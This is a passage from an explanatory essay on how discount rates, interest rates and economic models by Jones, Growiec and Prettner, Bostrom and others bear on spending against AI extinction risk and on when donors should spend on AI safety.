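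Human extinction is different because no fund can compensate people who do not exist. In Hanson's story, the places near the equator give up some protection but get cash they can enjoy. If the billionaire invests for the people of 2126 instead of protecting them, and humanity dies out in 2040, no one will be there to take the money. Any transfer between generations fails in the same way if there is no next generation to receive it. The investment is also a poor hedge against extinction, because it pays only if humanity survives.

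Money can still compensate people alive today for bearing a little more risk, if they receive it beforehand. Workers accept dangerous jobs for higher wages, and someone might take $100 now to accept an extra one-in-100,000 chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. A government could reasonably use such choices to estimate what present people would pay for safety. People who would otherwise be born after the catastrophe cannot make that bargain, and neither wages nor interest rates measure what survival would be worth to them.

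This does not make every safety project worth its cost. Summers and Zeckhauser hold that even human extinction should not count as infinitely bad. Suppose that about 10 billion people will be alive in 2056, and that spending $1 million now would lower the chance of extinction before then by one in a million. In expectation, that saves 10,000 people. Invested at 5 percent, the same money would grow to $4.3 million by 2056, or about $430 for each life the project would be expected to save. Most people would choose the project, but they would be weighing lives against money, and the 5 percent return determines only the amount of money.

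Opportunity cost applies in full when the alternative is another way of lowering the same risk. Suppose two projects each cost $10 million, and one would reduce the chance of extinction in the 2030s by one in 100,000 while the other would reduce it by three in 100,000. Choosing the first gives up two-thirds of what the money could have achieved. The discount rate cannot change this, because each project's benefit is its reduction in risk multiplied by the present value of survival, which is the same for both. Someone who discounts at 1.4 percent and someone who discounts at 7 percent may disagree about whether either project is worth $10 million, but they should agree about which is better.

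Investing can be one of those alternatives if the investor later spends the proceeds on the same risk. At 5 percent, $10 million becomes $12.8 million in five years. Leaving aside the chance that the catastrophe comes first, waiting is better if a dollar spent in five years will reduce the risk by more than 78 percent as much as a dollar spent now. The market return is an appropriate measure here because the fund only has to buy more safety than the money would buy today, not compensate anyone for extinction.

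## How expected growth and extinction risk change the rate

A 5 percent return is typical of an economy growing at roughly its usual pace. Advanced AI might make the economy grow many times faster, or it might kill everyone. People who took either possibility seriously would save and invest differently.

### The Ramsey rule at 30 percent growth

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use growth above 30 percent a year as their benchmark for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That is about ten times the usual rate. With δ at 1 percent and η at 1.5, the Ramsey rule gives:

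Growth of 2 percent: r = 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 percent

Growth of 30 percent: r = 1 + 1.5 × 30 = 46 percent

A payment of $1 million in ten years is worth $670,000 today at a discount rate of 4 percent, and only $10,000 at 46 percent. After a decade of 30 percent growth, people would consume 20 times as much as now, and an extra dollar would do them about 1/90 as much good. These figures use continuous compounding.

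The discount rate for any year depends on average growth up to that year. If growth stays at 2 percent for ten years and then jumps to 30, the rate for a benefit in year ten is 4 percent, while the rate for year twenty is 25 percent. A boom in the 2040s therefore doesn't justify discounting a disaster in the 2030s more heavily.

A rate of 46 percent might seem to make even survival nearly worthless if it is a decade away. But the rate applies to a little extra money, and people would pay far more to stay alive if they were rich. Estimates based on the risks people accept put the value of a life at 3 to 10 times lifetime consumption, according to Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*. Suppose it is 6 times, so that someone who consumes $50,000 a year values a year of life at $300,000. With the same δ and η as before, a year of life ten years from now is worth:

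| | 2% growth | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly consumption by then | $61,000 | $1 million |
| Value of the year of life, in money of that time | $418,000 | $34 million |
| Discount rate | 4% | 46% |
| Present value | $280,000 | $342,000 |

The $34 million looks absurd, but it means only that the person would pay about $340 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of losing the year. The present value is higher in the boom, despite the enormous discount rate. To see why, write u(c) for the welfare from a year of life at consumption c, with death counting as zero, and u′(c) for the welfare from one more dollar. The present value multiplies what a dollar in year t is worth today by what the year of life is worth in dollars of year t:

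PV = e^(−δt) · [u′(c_t) / u′(c_0)] × [u(c_t) / u′(c_t)] = e^(−δt) · u(c_t) / u′(c_0)

The value of an extra dollar in year t cancels out, so growth affects the answer only by making life better in that year, and time affects it only through δ.

How much being richer improves life depends on η. Being 20 times richer makes a year of life worth 50 percent more if η is 1, 26 percent more if it is 1.5 and 16 percent more if it is 2. *The Economics of p(doom)* weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction, and also finds that its results are extremely sensitive to η.

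### Adding the chance of extinction

If humanity faces a yearly extinction hazard M, the rate people apply to their own saving becomes

r = δ + ηg + M

Expected growth and extinction risk both raise interest rates. People who expect a boom have little need to save because they expect to be rich anyway, and people who expect extinction doubt they will be around to spend their savings. Both groups want to save less and borrow more, so interest rates have to rise until enough people are willing to lend.

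The table shows the interest rate at which people would be content with their current saving, again with δ at 1 percent and η at 1.5.

| What people expect over the next ten years | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Certain growth of 2% a year | 4.0% |
| A 20% chance of 30% growth instead | 6.2% |
| A 20% chance of extinction | 6.2% |
| A 20% chance of a disaster that halves consumption | 0.9% |

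The second and third rows are almost identical because an extra dollar is worth almost nothing if people become 20 times richer, and nothing if they go extinct. A disaster that leaves survivors has the opposite effect. The survivors would badly need the money, so people who expect such a disaster save more and accept a lower return. AI risk can therefore raise or lower interest rates, depending on whether people expect extinction or a ruined economy.

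Some evidence suggests that people invest less in the future when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite a study from Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. Another study found that people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both studies concern people's own deaths, though, rather than human extinction. Someone who sees a 20 percent chance of extinction also sees an 80 percent chance of having to repay whatever they borrow.

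### Hazards that spending can lower

Extinction risk is a reason to discount benefits that people will enjoy only if they survive, but not to discount spending that lowers that risk. A two-period model shows the difference.

Society has an income of y in the first period. It spends x on safety, invests k in ordinary projects that return R per dollar, and consumes the rest. Between the periods humanity dies out with probability m(x), which falls as safety spending rises. Survivors consume Rk and have welfare v(Rk), and extinction counts as zero. With β as the weight on the second period (slightly below 1 if δ is positive), total expected welfare is

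W = u(y − x − k) + β · (1 − m(x)) · v(Rk)

At the best plan, the last dollar in each use does as much good as a dollar of consumption today:

Ordinary investment: u′(y − x − k) = β · (1 − m) · R · v′(Rk)

Safety spending: u′(y − x − k) = β · (−m′(x)) · v(Rk)

The chance of survival, 1 − m, multiplies the benefit of ordinary investment but does not appear in the condition for safety spending. The benefit of safety spending depends on how much another dollar reduces the risk, −m′(x), and on the survivors' total welfare.

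If the extinction risk is 20 percent instead of 2 percent, a railway that opens in the second period loses about 18 percent of its expected value, because its passengers are less likely to exist. A safety project that cuts the risk by one percentage point is worth the same as before, since it still adds one point to the chance of survival. A project that removes a tenth of the risk is worth ten times as much as before.

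Other extinction risks reduce the value of safety spending. Preventing an AI catastrophe in 2035 achieves less if a nuclear war or a pandemic is likely to kill everyone in 2045. With δ at zero and an extinction risk of 1 percent a year from all other causes, preventing the AI catastrophe gives humanity about 100 more years on average, compared with about 1,000 if that risk is 0.1 percent.

The same reasoning applies if the AI risk recurs. Suppose it is 1 percent every year and there are no other dangers. A project that removes the risk for one year adds about one year to humanity's expected future of 100 years, while one that halves the risk permanently adds 100 years. The annual risk also matters if a project takes time to work. At 2 percent a year, the catastrophe has about a 10 percent chance of happening before a five-year project is ready.

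This makes it risky to use an existing discount rate for safety spending. The British Treasury's old 3.5 percent rate included 1 point for catastrophic and systemic risks, which is reasonable for a railway. Market rates could contain a similar allowance. If investors expected a 20 percent chance of extinction within ten years, the real interest rate in the table would rise from 4 to 6.2 percent. An official who applied the new rate to a project that would remove that risk would undervalue its benefits in year ten by a fifth, because the rate would still include the risk.

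### Whether safety spending works like insurance

A project's discount rate also depends on whether it pays off when people are rich or when they are poor. Suppose that in ten years people will be either twice as rich as now or half as rich, with even odds. One project pays $100 if they are rich and another, which is in effect insurance, pays $100 if they are poor. Both pay $50 on average. With η at 1.5 and δ at zero, the first is worth $18 today and the second $141, because money does much more good when people have little of it. The discount rate is therefore about 10 percent a year for the first project and minus 10 percent for the second.

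Some safety work resembles the second project. If an AI system could wreck power grids or banks and leave millions of people poor, preventing that would protect consumption when it was scarcest, so a low or even negative discount rate would apply.

Extinction is a harder case because it leaves nobody poor. Work that prevents it brings benefits in worlds where AI became powerful enough to kill everyone but didn't, and people in those worlds may well be very rich. The main benefit to them is being alive, and a year of life is worth somewhat more to people who are rich. The prospect of a rich future therefore does not weaken the case for preventing extinction, and the case does not depend on an insurance premium. A high discount rate would be appropriate if the benefit were a little extra money for rich people, such as from preventing software faults that cost a booming economy 1 percent of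 its income.

Martin and Pindyck studied how much preventing a catastrophe is worth when society faces several at once. In their simplest example, each of two disasters will certainly halve future consumption unless society averts it. With η at 2 and no discounting, people would give up 33 percent of their consumption, now and later, to avert one disaster if it were the only one. They would give up 40 percent if the other disaster were also coming, because that disaster would make them poorer and each remaining dollar more valuable. They would give up 60 percent to avert both.

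Now suppose that averting either disaster costs 35 percent of consumption. Each project looks worthwhile by itself, since averting the disaster is worth 40 percent. But after society averts one disaster, averting the other is worth just 33 percent, so the best plan is to avert only one.

Martin and Pindyck applied a fuller version of the model to seven threats, including a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism and a climate catastrophe, but not AI. They called their numbers rough. The benefit of averting each threat exceeded its cost, but the best plan was to avert only five of them if η is 2 and four if η is 4. A society that had already averted all seven should take on another such project only if its benefits, measured in welfare, were about 1.5 times its costs at an η of 2, or 5.4 times at an η of 4. No society has come close to averting all seven, so the required ratio for AI safety is lower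 today. The model also implies that halving the likelihood of a catastrophe is worth more than half as much as eliminating it. This strengthens the case for AI safety spending, since nobody expects it to remove the risk completely.

Martin and Pindyck's 2015 model treats catastrophes as losses of consumption. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020), they added events that kill people without changing survivors' consumption. They found that society should be willing to give up more than 10 percent of consumption to avoid future pandemics, and that a good part of that figure was due to the background risk of economic disasters.

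That last finding might not apply to extinction. It depends on treating a death as equivalent to a very large fall in consumption, which reduces welfare more when people are already poor. Most economists instead assume that welfare falls to zero at death. On that assumption, other disasters slightly reduce what people today should pay to prevent extinction, because the future they would save is poorer.

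### Evidence from interest rates

If investors expect either explosive growth or extinction within a few decades, long-term real interest rates should already be high. Chow and colleagues proposed using those rates to forecast when transformative AI will arrive.

Chow and colleagues first had to show that expected growth raises interest rates, which earlier studies had often failed to find. Those studies usually estimated expected inflation from past inflation and subtracted it from ordinary bond yields. Chow and colleagues mainly used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so their yields measure real rates directly. They also used professional forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries and adjusted for the risk of government default.

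When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by 1 percentage point, real interest rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates between 0.2 and 1 point. If that relationship held for much larger changes, a jump from 2 to 30 percent growth would add about 15 points to interest rates. That is far less than the Ramsey rule implies with η at 1.5, but it would still be easy to detect. However, expected growth explained only a small part of the movement in interest rates, and nobody has observed forecasts of 30 percent growth.

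At the end of 2022, the ten-year real rate in the United States was 1.6 percent. Based on past patterns, that rate would correspond to growth of about 2.6 percent a year over the following decade. Chow and colleagues considered such growth incompatible with safe transformative AI arriving in that time, though they warned against taking the exact figure seriously.

Real rates have risen since the start of the decade. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, report that many estimates of the US natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances, have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. A Reuters columnist suggested in May 2026 that long-term bond markets might at last be adjusting to AI spending plans, although oil-driven inflation was also pushing yields up. In the simple model above, a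 new 10 percent chance of either extinction or a 30 percent boom would raise the ten-year rate by 1 point.

But AI does not seem to have caused the rise. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and were still lower six weeks later. They should have risen if the new models made investors expect extinction or faster growth.

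With so few events and so much other news, such a pattern could be due to chance. Andrews and Farboodi therefore repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After allowing for the many bonds they tested, they found that the result for the 15 trading days on each side of a release would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time. For 30 days on each side, the figure was 13 percent, which is weak evidence.

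They then divided the releases by whether the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer or further away on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the forecast moved closer, and showed no significant change around the other 13. So investors seem to respond to news about AI progress, but in the opposite direction from the one Chow and colleagues predicted.

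Christensen and Rudebusch found much the same with another method. Over the three-day windows around AI releases, four estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of between 0.23 and 0.35 points. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the rise since 2020, and they called the rest a puzzle. Their release dates come from the same line of research, so their result is only partly independent confirmation.

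### Objections to reading forecasts off bond prices

Andrews and Farboodi calculated that, in the simplest model with η at 2, these falls in yields would mean that the average release lowered expected annual growth by 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly probability of an extreme event by 0.1 points. The extreme event could be extinction or an economy so rich that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, this adds up to 1.5 points of growth or 3 points of probability. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid AI progress made investors so much gloomier about growth or so much less worried about extinction, and Andrews and Farboodi looked for other explanations.

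The people who hold safe bonds may not be the people who gain from AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. If most of the gains go to shareholders and workers fear for their wages, worried households will buy safe bonds even during a boom. In an earlier model by Maresca (2025), households race to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, and expectations of AI push interest rates up. The direction of the effect evidently depends on details that nobody can yet observe.

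Uncertainty about growth can also hide a boom. Chow and colleagues give a version of the Ramsey rule that allows for it:

r = δ + ηg − ½η² · Var

where Var is the variance of growth. With η at 1.5, an ordinary standard deviation of 2 percentage points lowers the rate by less than 0.05 points, but a standard deviation of 20 points lowers it by 4.5. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer from the technology companies' huge investments that long-term growth should average about 7 percent, with a great deal of risk. In their model this raises the safe interest rate by only about half a point. A reader of bond yields could easily mistake that for no change at all.

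Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only brought more of the same goods, people would soon have little use for extra money. If AI instead brings new goods, such as treatments for ageing, an extra dollar could remain as valuable as it is now, and people expecting the boom would have no reason to save less. Chow and colleagues accept that interest rates would not rise in that case unless people expected extinction.

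Interest rates may also depend on the kind of AI being developed. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fall after releases of closed models, which companies keep under their own control, but rise after releases of open models, which anyone can download and run. The two effects could partly cancel out in overall interest rates.

Finally, traders have little to gain from correcting bond prices that ignore extinction. A trader who expects humanity to die out in 2036 can bet on higher interest rates today, but will profit only if other investors come to share that fear before then. If they never do, the trader loses money every year until 2036 and cannot collect afterwards. Low yields are therefore much weaker evidence against extinction than against an ordinary boom, and a government deciding what to spend on AI safety would have to estimate the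 risk of extinction in some other way.

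## How much a society should spend

Governments already value protection from death by looking at how much money people will give up for a slightly lower chance of dying. This method does not depend on bond prices.

### The price of a small risk

If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use about $10 million when they write safety rules.

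Jones applies the same value of $10 million a life to AI, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. GDP per person is about $85,000, so people would pay more than a year's income. The sum is this large because it would buy the average American a better chance of living another 40 years. Spread over 20 years, the payment comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of GDP.

Jones compares this with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of those it infected. Americans cut back their activity so much that the country lost nearly 4 percent of GDP. Jones does not claim that 4 percent was the right amount. In earlier work, he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that it would have been worth paying 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

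Multiplying the value of a life by the risk of death does not work for larger risks. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 10 percent risk would be worth $1 million, which most people do not have. A model therefore has to account for each additional dollar being harder to give up than the last.

The $10 million comes from choices people make about their own lives, so it already reflects how much they discount their later years. An analyst who uses it needs a discount rate only for the wait until the catastrophe and for the welfare of people not yet born.

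### Jones's condition for the best budget

In Jones's model, society gives up a share s of its income to lower the risk of extinction, m. The rule that the last dollar of safety spending should do as much good as a dollar of consumption then becomes

s / (1 − s) = E × m × v

Here E is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and v is the present value of people's remaining lives, measured in years of consumption. The discount rate affects only v. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so $10 million is roughly 180 years' worth. If E is 0.01, which Jones considers low, and m is 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

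To go beyond this rough answer, Jones has to assume how much spending reduces the risk. In the main case, the risk starts at 1 percent and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP removes half of that removable part, which brings the risk down to 0.75 percent. The danger comes in ten years, when a 40-year-old has about 30 years left, so Jones lowers the value of a life to $7.5 million and discounts it at 1 percent a year. The elasticity η is 2.

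The answer is the 15.8 percent of GDP a year mentioned at the start, which brings the risk down to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption changed | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| The risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3 |
| The risk starts at 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
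| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9 |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2 |

More effective spending can lower the best budget, because society gets most of the available safety for less money.

Since nobody knows the right values, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The initial risk, for example, ranged from 0 to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. But in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

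### Counting all ten years of cost

These figures seem much too high for the assumptions behind them. In the main case, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is $85,000 per person. The spending fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, yet in the model society spends 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years, or more than one and a half years of GDP in total.

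The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The formula counts the safety gained from ten years of spending but only one year of the consumption lost to it. If all ten years of lost consumption are counted, the best level of spending is zero in the main case and, by a rough calculation, in about four-fifths of the random runs.

With the full cost included, the model still gives large budgets if the initial risk is higher: 15.8 percent of GDP for a 10 percent risk, and 8.3 percent for a 5 percent risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, though these estimates were not for a single decade.

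A modest budget is also easier to defend than the model suggests. In slides from August 2025, Jones called it straightforward to justify a third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion. The lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion at $10 million each, so $100 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk by 3 in 100,000. To do that, the money would have to be about two and a half times as effective as in the main case. That seems plausible, since the first $100 billion can go to the most promising work.

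### What the discount rate changes

Jones keeps the discount rate at 1 percent throughout. The table shows results for different rates, with an initial risk of 10 percent and all ten years of cost included. The results for later generations include a new generation as large as today's population every 30 years, starting when the danger passes, with each life valued at $20 million, the figure Jones uses for people not yet born.

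| Discount rate | Best spending, people now alive | Best spending, all generations | Lowest risk worth any spending, people now alive | Lowest risk worth any spending, all generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17% of GDP | 60% of GDP | 2.2% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 16% | 41% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 14% | 31% | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| 7% | 9% | 24% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

If only people now alive count, raising the discount rate from 0.1 to 7 percent roughly halves the best budget and doubles the lowest risk worth acting on. The effect is no larger because the danger is ten years away, which gives discounting little time to compound. A tenfold disagreement about the risk itself is much larger than this twofold effect.

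When the calculation includes later generations, the discount rate matters most for small risks. At a discount rate of 7 percent, society should spend nothing on a risk of 0.5 percent, but at 0.1 percent it should spend on a risk even one-twentieth that size. The best budget for a 10 percent risk changes less with the discount rate, because each further dollar buys less safety and is harder for people to give up.

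### How much risk a planner would accept

Jones assumes that advanced AI will arrive. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner ask whether a planner acting for all of humanity should allow it. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year forever if there is no AI takeover, and by 30 percent a year in the baseline if there is one, unless the AI is misaligned and everyone dies.

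With a discount rate of 3 percent and η at 1.5, the planner goes ahead only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. If extinction is certain to come eventually, it must be at least 196 years away. The discount rate affects the two answers very differently:

| Discount rate | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Shortest acceptable time until certain extinction |
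|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.08% | 3,567 years |
| 1% | 0.22% | 613 years |
| 3% | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 5% | 0.28% | 118 years |

If AI would cause extinction immediately, humanity risks its whole future for a better one. A higher discount rate lowers the present value of both futures, so the acceptable chance of extinction hardly changes as the rate rises from 1 to 5 percent. If extinction would come only after an economic boom, a planner who discounts heavily cares much less about the loss.

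The elasticity η matters far more. At 3 percent, the acceptable chance of immediate extinction is 45 percent if η is 1, but about 0.001 percent if η is 2. When η is above 1, welfare has an upper limit no matter how much people consume, so people already close to that limit gain little from a boom.

The published results rest on an implicit assumption that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life stops being worth living, which puts them within half a percent of the ceiling. If they consumed only 100 times that amount, the acceptable risk would be about 6 percent instead of 0.28 percent. The baseline figure is therefore weak evidence that society should reject a risk of 1 percent.

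Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up, every year for ever, to remove the risk completely. They use an η of 1, because with higher values the planner would give up almost everything. If the risk lowers expected lifetime welfare by L, the share worth giving up is

1 − e^(−δL)

For a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, with the baseline rate and growth, L is about 69 and the share is 87.5 percent. Even avoiding a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction, followed by a 1 percent chance 50 years later, is worth 25 percent of consumption in the baseline and at least 10 percent at every discount rate from 0.2 to 5 percent.

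These figures are the most the planner would pay for complete safety, which spending may not be able to achieve. Jones uses a model to look for the best budget when spending removes only part of the risk. Someone might be willing to pay 25 percent of their income for a cure and still be right to spend nothing on a drug that hardly works.

### Risks worth taking for longer lives

AI could also save lives, which changes how much risk people should accept. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) weighs faster growth against the chance that AI kills everyone. If AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, there is a one-in-three chance that everyone is dead after 40 years, and otherwise people are more than 50 times richer. Jones was surprised that people with an η of 1 would take that gamble, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. With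 η at 2 or 3, the acceptable risk falls to 2 percent or less.

The answer changes again if AI cures diseases. Jones found that people with an η of 3 would accept a 25 percent risk of extinction if AI halved death rates. This is because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, and it makes little difference to a person whether they die from cancer or from AI. The result holds even if the social discount rate is zero.

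In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 percent.

Waiting may be better still, because safety work lowers the risk in the meantime. But 2.5 percent of people die each year they wait. Bostrom's model has people launch once the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

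(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + δ + r)

where m₀ is today's death rate of 2.5 percent, m₁ is the later rate of 0.07 percent, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If r is about 1 percent, people who do not discount should launch at a 69 percent risk, and those who discount at 3 percent should wait until it falls to 37 percent. Discounting favours waiting because most of the extra life is centuries away, while a failed launch costs people the years just ahead.

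*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits for an initial risk of 50 percent:

| Yearly fall in the risk | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3%, and later life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | 29.1 years | Launch at once |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |

About half of the people now alive would die during a 29-year wait. The last column shows that a higher discount rate shortens the wait if life after the launch is enough of an improvement, because impatient people want that improvement sooner. A high rate is therefore not always a reason for caution.

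The model does not include a safety budget, but it implies that safety work is very valuable. With an initial risk of 50 percent and no discounting, people can expect about 700 more years of life if the risk falls by 1 percent a year, and about 910 if it falls by 10 percent a year.

Bostrom leaves out future generations and does not treat his results as policy advice. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom argues that Bostrom should take responsibility for that choice of focus, since policymakers might act on the results. Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and thinks a launch should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. His point about preferences seems strong, although Bostrom partly allows for it. Some versions of Bostrom's model assume that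 people are reluctant to gamble with the years they already have, and set the degree of reluctance at a typical value from health economics. The 6.7-year wait in the table then grows to 8.4 years, but people in the model still launch at a risk of about 20 percent.

The models disagree partly because they answer different questions:

| Model | Discount rate | Whose welfare counts | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
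| Jones on safety spending | 1% | People now alive | Spend 15.8% of GDP a year against a 1% risk, or nothing if all ten years of cost count |
| Jones, with later people | 1% | People now alive and as many later people | Spend 29.5%, or about 5% if all ten years of cost count |
| *The Economics of p(doom)*, accepting AI | 3% | Humanity for as long as it lasts | Accept AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28% |
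| *The Economics of p(doom)*, paying for safety | 0.2% to 5% | Humanity for as long as it lasts | Give up at least 10% of consumption a year to remove two 1% risks |
| Jones on growth and longer life | As low as 0% | Society as a whole | Accept a 25% risk if AI halves death rates |
| Bostrom | 0% | People now alive | Launch at once at a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year |
| Bostrom | 3% | People now alive | Wait 29 years in the same case |

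### What the money would buy

Nobody knows how much safety a large budget would buy. Jones's figures for effectiveness were chosen as plausible guesses, and no experiment or historical record supports them. According to Gilson, 1 percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that only about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment in 2022. The field has grown since then, but it could not absorb hundreds of billions of dollars quickly without wasting much of the money.

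Besides funding research, a society can spend on safety by giving up output. Jones counts the output that Americans gave up during the pandemic as spending on safety, and a slower rollout of AI would have a similar cost. He mentions two possible strategies, slowing down and concentrating on narrow uses such as medical research. A slowdown could easily cost several percent of GDP, but it might not make anyone safer. Bostrom warns that development could move to less careful countries, or that computing power could build up and make later progress more sudden.

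Another objection is that the same money could save more lives elsewhere. A project that saves a life for $9 million passes the government's test, but it is a poor choice if road safety or medical care could save one for $2 million. At $2 million per life, $100 billion would save 50,000 lives. To match that, AI safety spending would have to lower the risk to Americans by about 15 in 100,000, instead of 3.

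Safety spending is much harder to justify for someone who cares equally about people everywhere. Charities that hand out malaria nets can save a life for roughly $5,000, so $1 billion would save about 200,000 people. To match that, $1 billion of safety spending would have to lower the risk of human extinction by about 1 in 40,000. The American cost-benefit test requires a reduction of only about 1 in 3.4 million. Cheap ways to save lives would run out long before a government had spent $310 billion a year on them, so this objection is strongest against the first few billion dollars.

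Under the assumptions used earlier, counting later generations multiplies the value of avoiding extinction by about 4 at a discount rate of 7 percent and by about 90 at 0.1 percent. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, do not think democratic governments can base policy on a value that includes later generations, since it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people today. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without giving the far future any special weight.

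## When a donor should spend

A donor who has set money aside for AI safety still has to decide when to spend it. A foundation with $100 million can spend it this year, or invest it at 7 percent and have $197 million in ten years.

A donor does more good by waiting as long as the fund grows faster than each dollar loses its power to do good. The yearly rate of that loss is the philanthropic discount rate. At a rate of 4 percent, the $197 million will do as much good in ten years as $131 million would now, so the foundation should wait. At 10 percent, it will do only as much as $69 million would, so the foundation should spend now.

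*Effective Altruism Spending Strategies* (Irlam 2017) advises donors to hold back while they are still learning how to give well. The best schedule in the paper achieved 19 to 29 percent more than spending at a constant rate, depending on the cause, and Irlam called timing only moderately important.

### How money loses its power to do good

Dickens (2020), in *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, set pure time preference aside and looked for practical reasons why later money might achieve less.

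| Source of decay | Yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.001% to 0.2% |
| AI that makes money useless | 0.001% to 3% |
| Expropriation | 0% to 0.05% |
| Value drift in an institution | 0.5% |
| Value drift in an individual | 10% |
| Changes in opportunities | −10% to 10% |

Extinction counts as decay even for a donor who is trying to prevent it, because money still in the fund when the catastrophe happens can no longer help. (This is a reason to hurry, not a reason to mark down the benefits of preventing the catastrophe.)

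Advanced AI could also make donations useless by making everyone rich. In 2020 Metaculus users gave even odds of general AI by 2043, or about a 3 percent chance each year. Dickens used that figure as the upper limit on the yearly chance that donations become useless, which assumes that general AI would always have this effect.

Expropriation is a small risk by comparison. Of 23 major countries, only Russia and China had a nationwide expropriation between 1900 and 2018. Weighting countries by the size of their stock markets gives a risk of 0.05 percent a year.

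Value drift means that whoever controls the money later spends it on aims the present donor would reject. The 10 percent figure for individuals comes from surveys of people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In one informal poll, only 45 percent of a person's contacts were still involved after five years, which implies a rate nearer 15 percent a year. The 0.5 percent figure for institutions rests on the economist Philip Trammell's quick look at old foundations and on how often nations cease to exist. It may be too low, since an institution can survive for centuries while its aims change completely.

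A donor can avoid much of the individual risk by moving the money into a foundation or a donor-advised fund, an account that can pay out only to charities. The donor can't later spend the money on themselves, but they could still change their mind about AI.

Changes in opportunities have by far the widest range. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that its most cost-effective charity could do as much good as saving a life for $2,066 in 2012 and for $443 in 2019, adjusted for inflation. If those estimates were accurate, opportunities improved so fast that a donor should have waited. Dickens warned against taking the estimates literally, but thought donors to less developed causes might be learning fast enough to make their overall discount rate negative.

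AI safety donors can learn by waiting, and they know much more about what advanced systems look like than they did ten years ago. But some opportunities have a deadline, since research on how to train a system safely has to be done before its developers train it. And if every donor waits for better evidence about which safety work succeeds, nobody pays for the work that would produce that evidence.

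Dickens put the rate for an institution at 0.5 to 2.3 percent, leaving out changes in opportunities. The upper figure seems to include 1.8 percent for AI, taken from older expert surveys. With the table's 3 percent instead, the upper figure would be about 3.75 percent.

All of these figures are too low for someone who expects transformative AI soon. An even chance that money will be useless within four years is equivalent to a discount rate of about 17 percent a year, which is larger than every other item except perhaps changes in opportunities.

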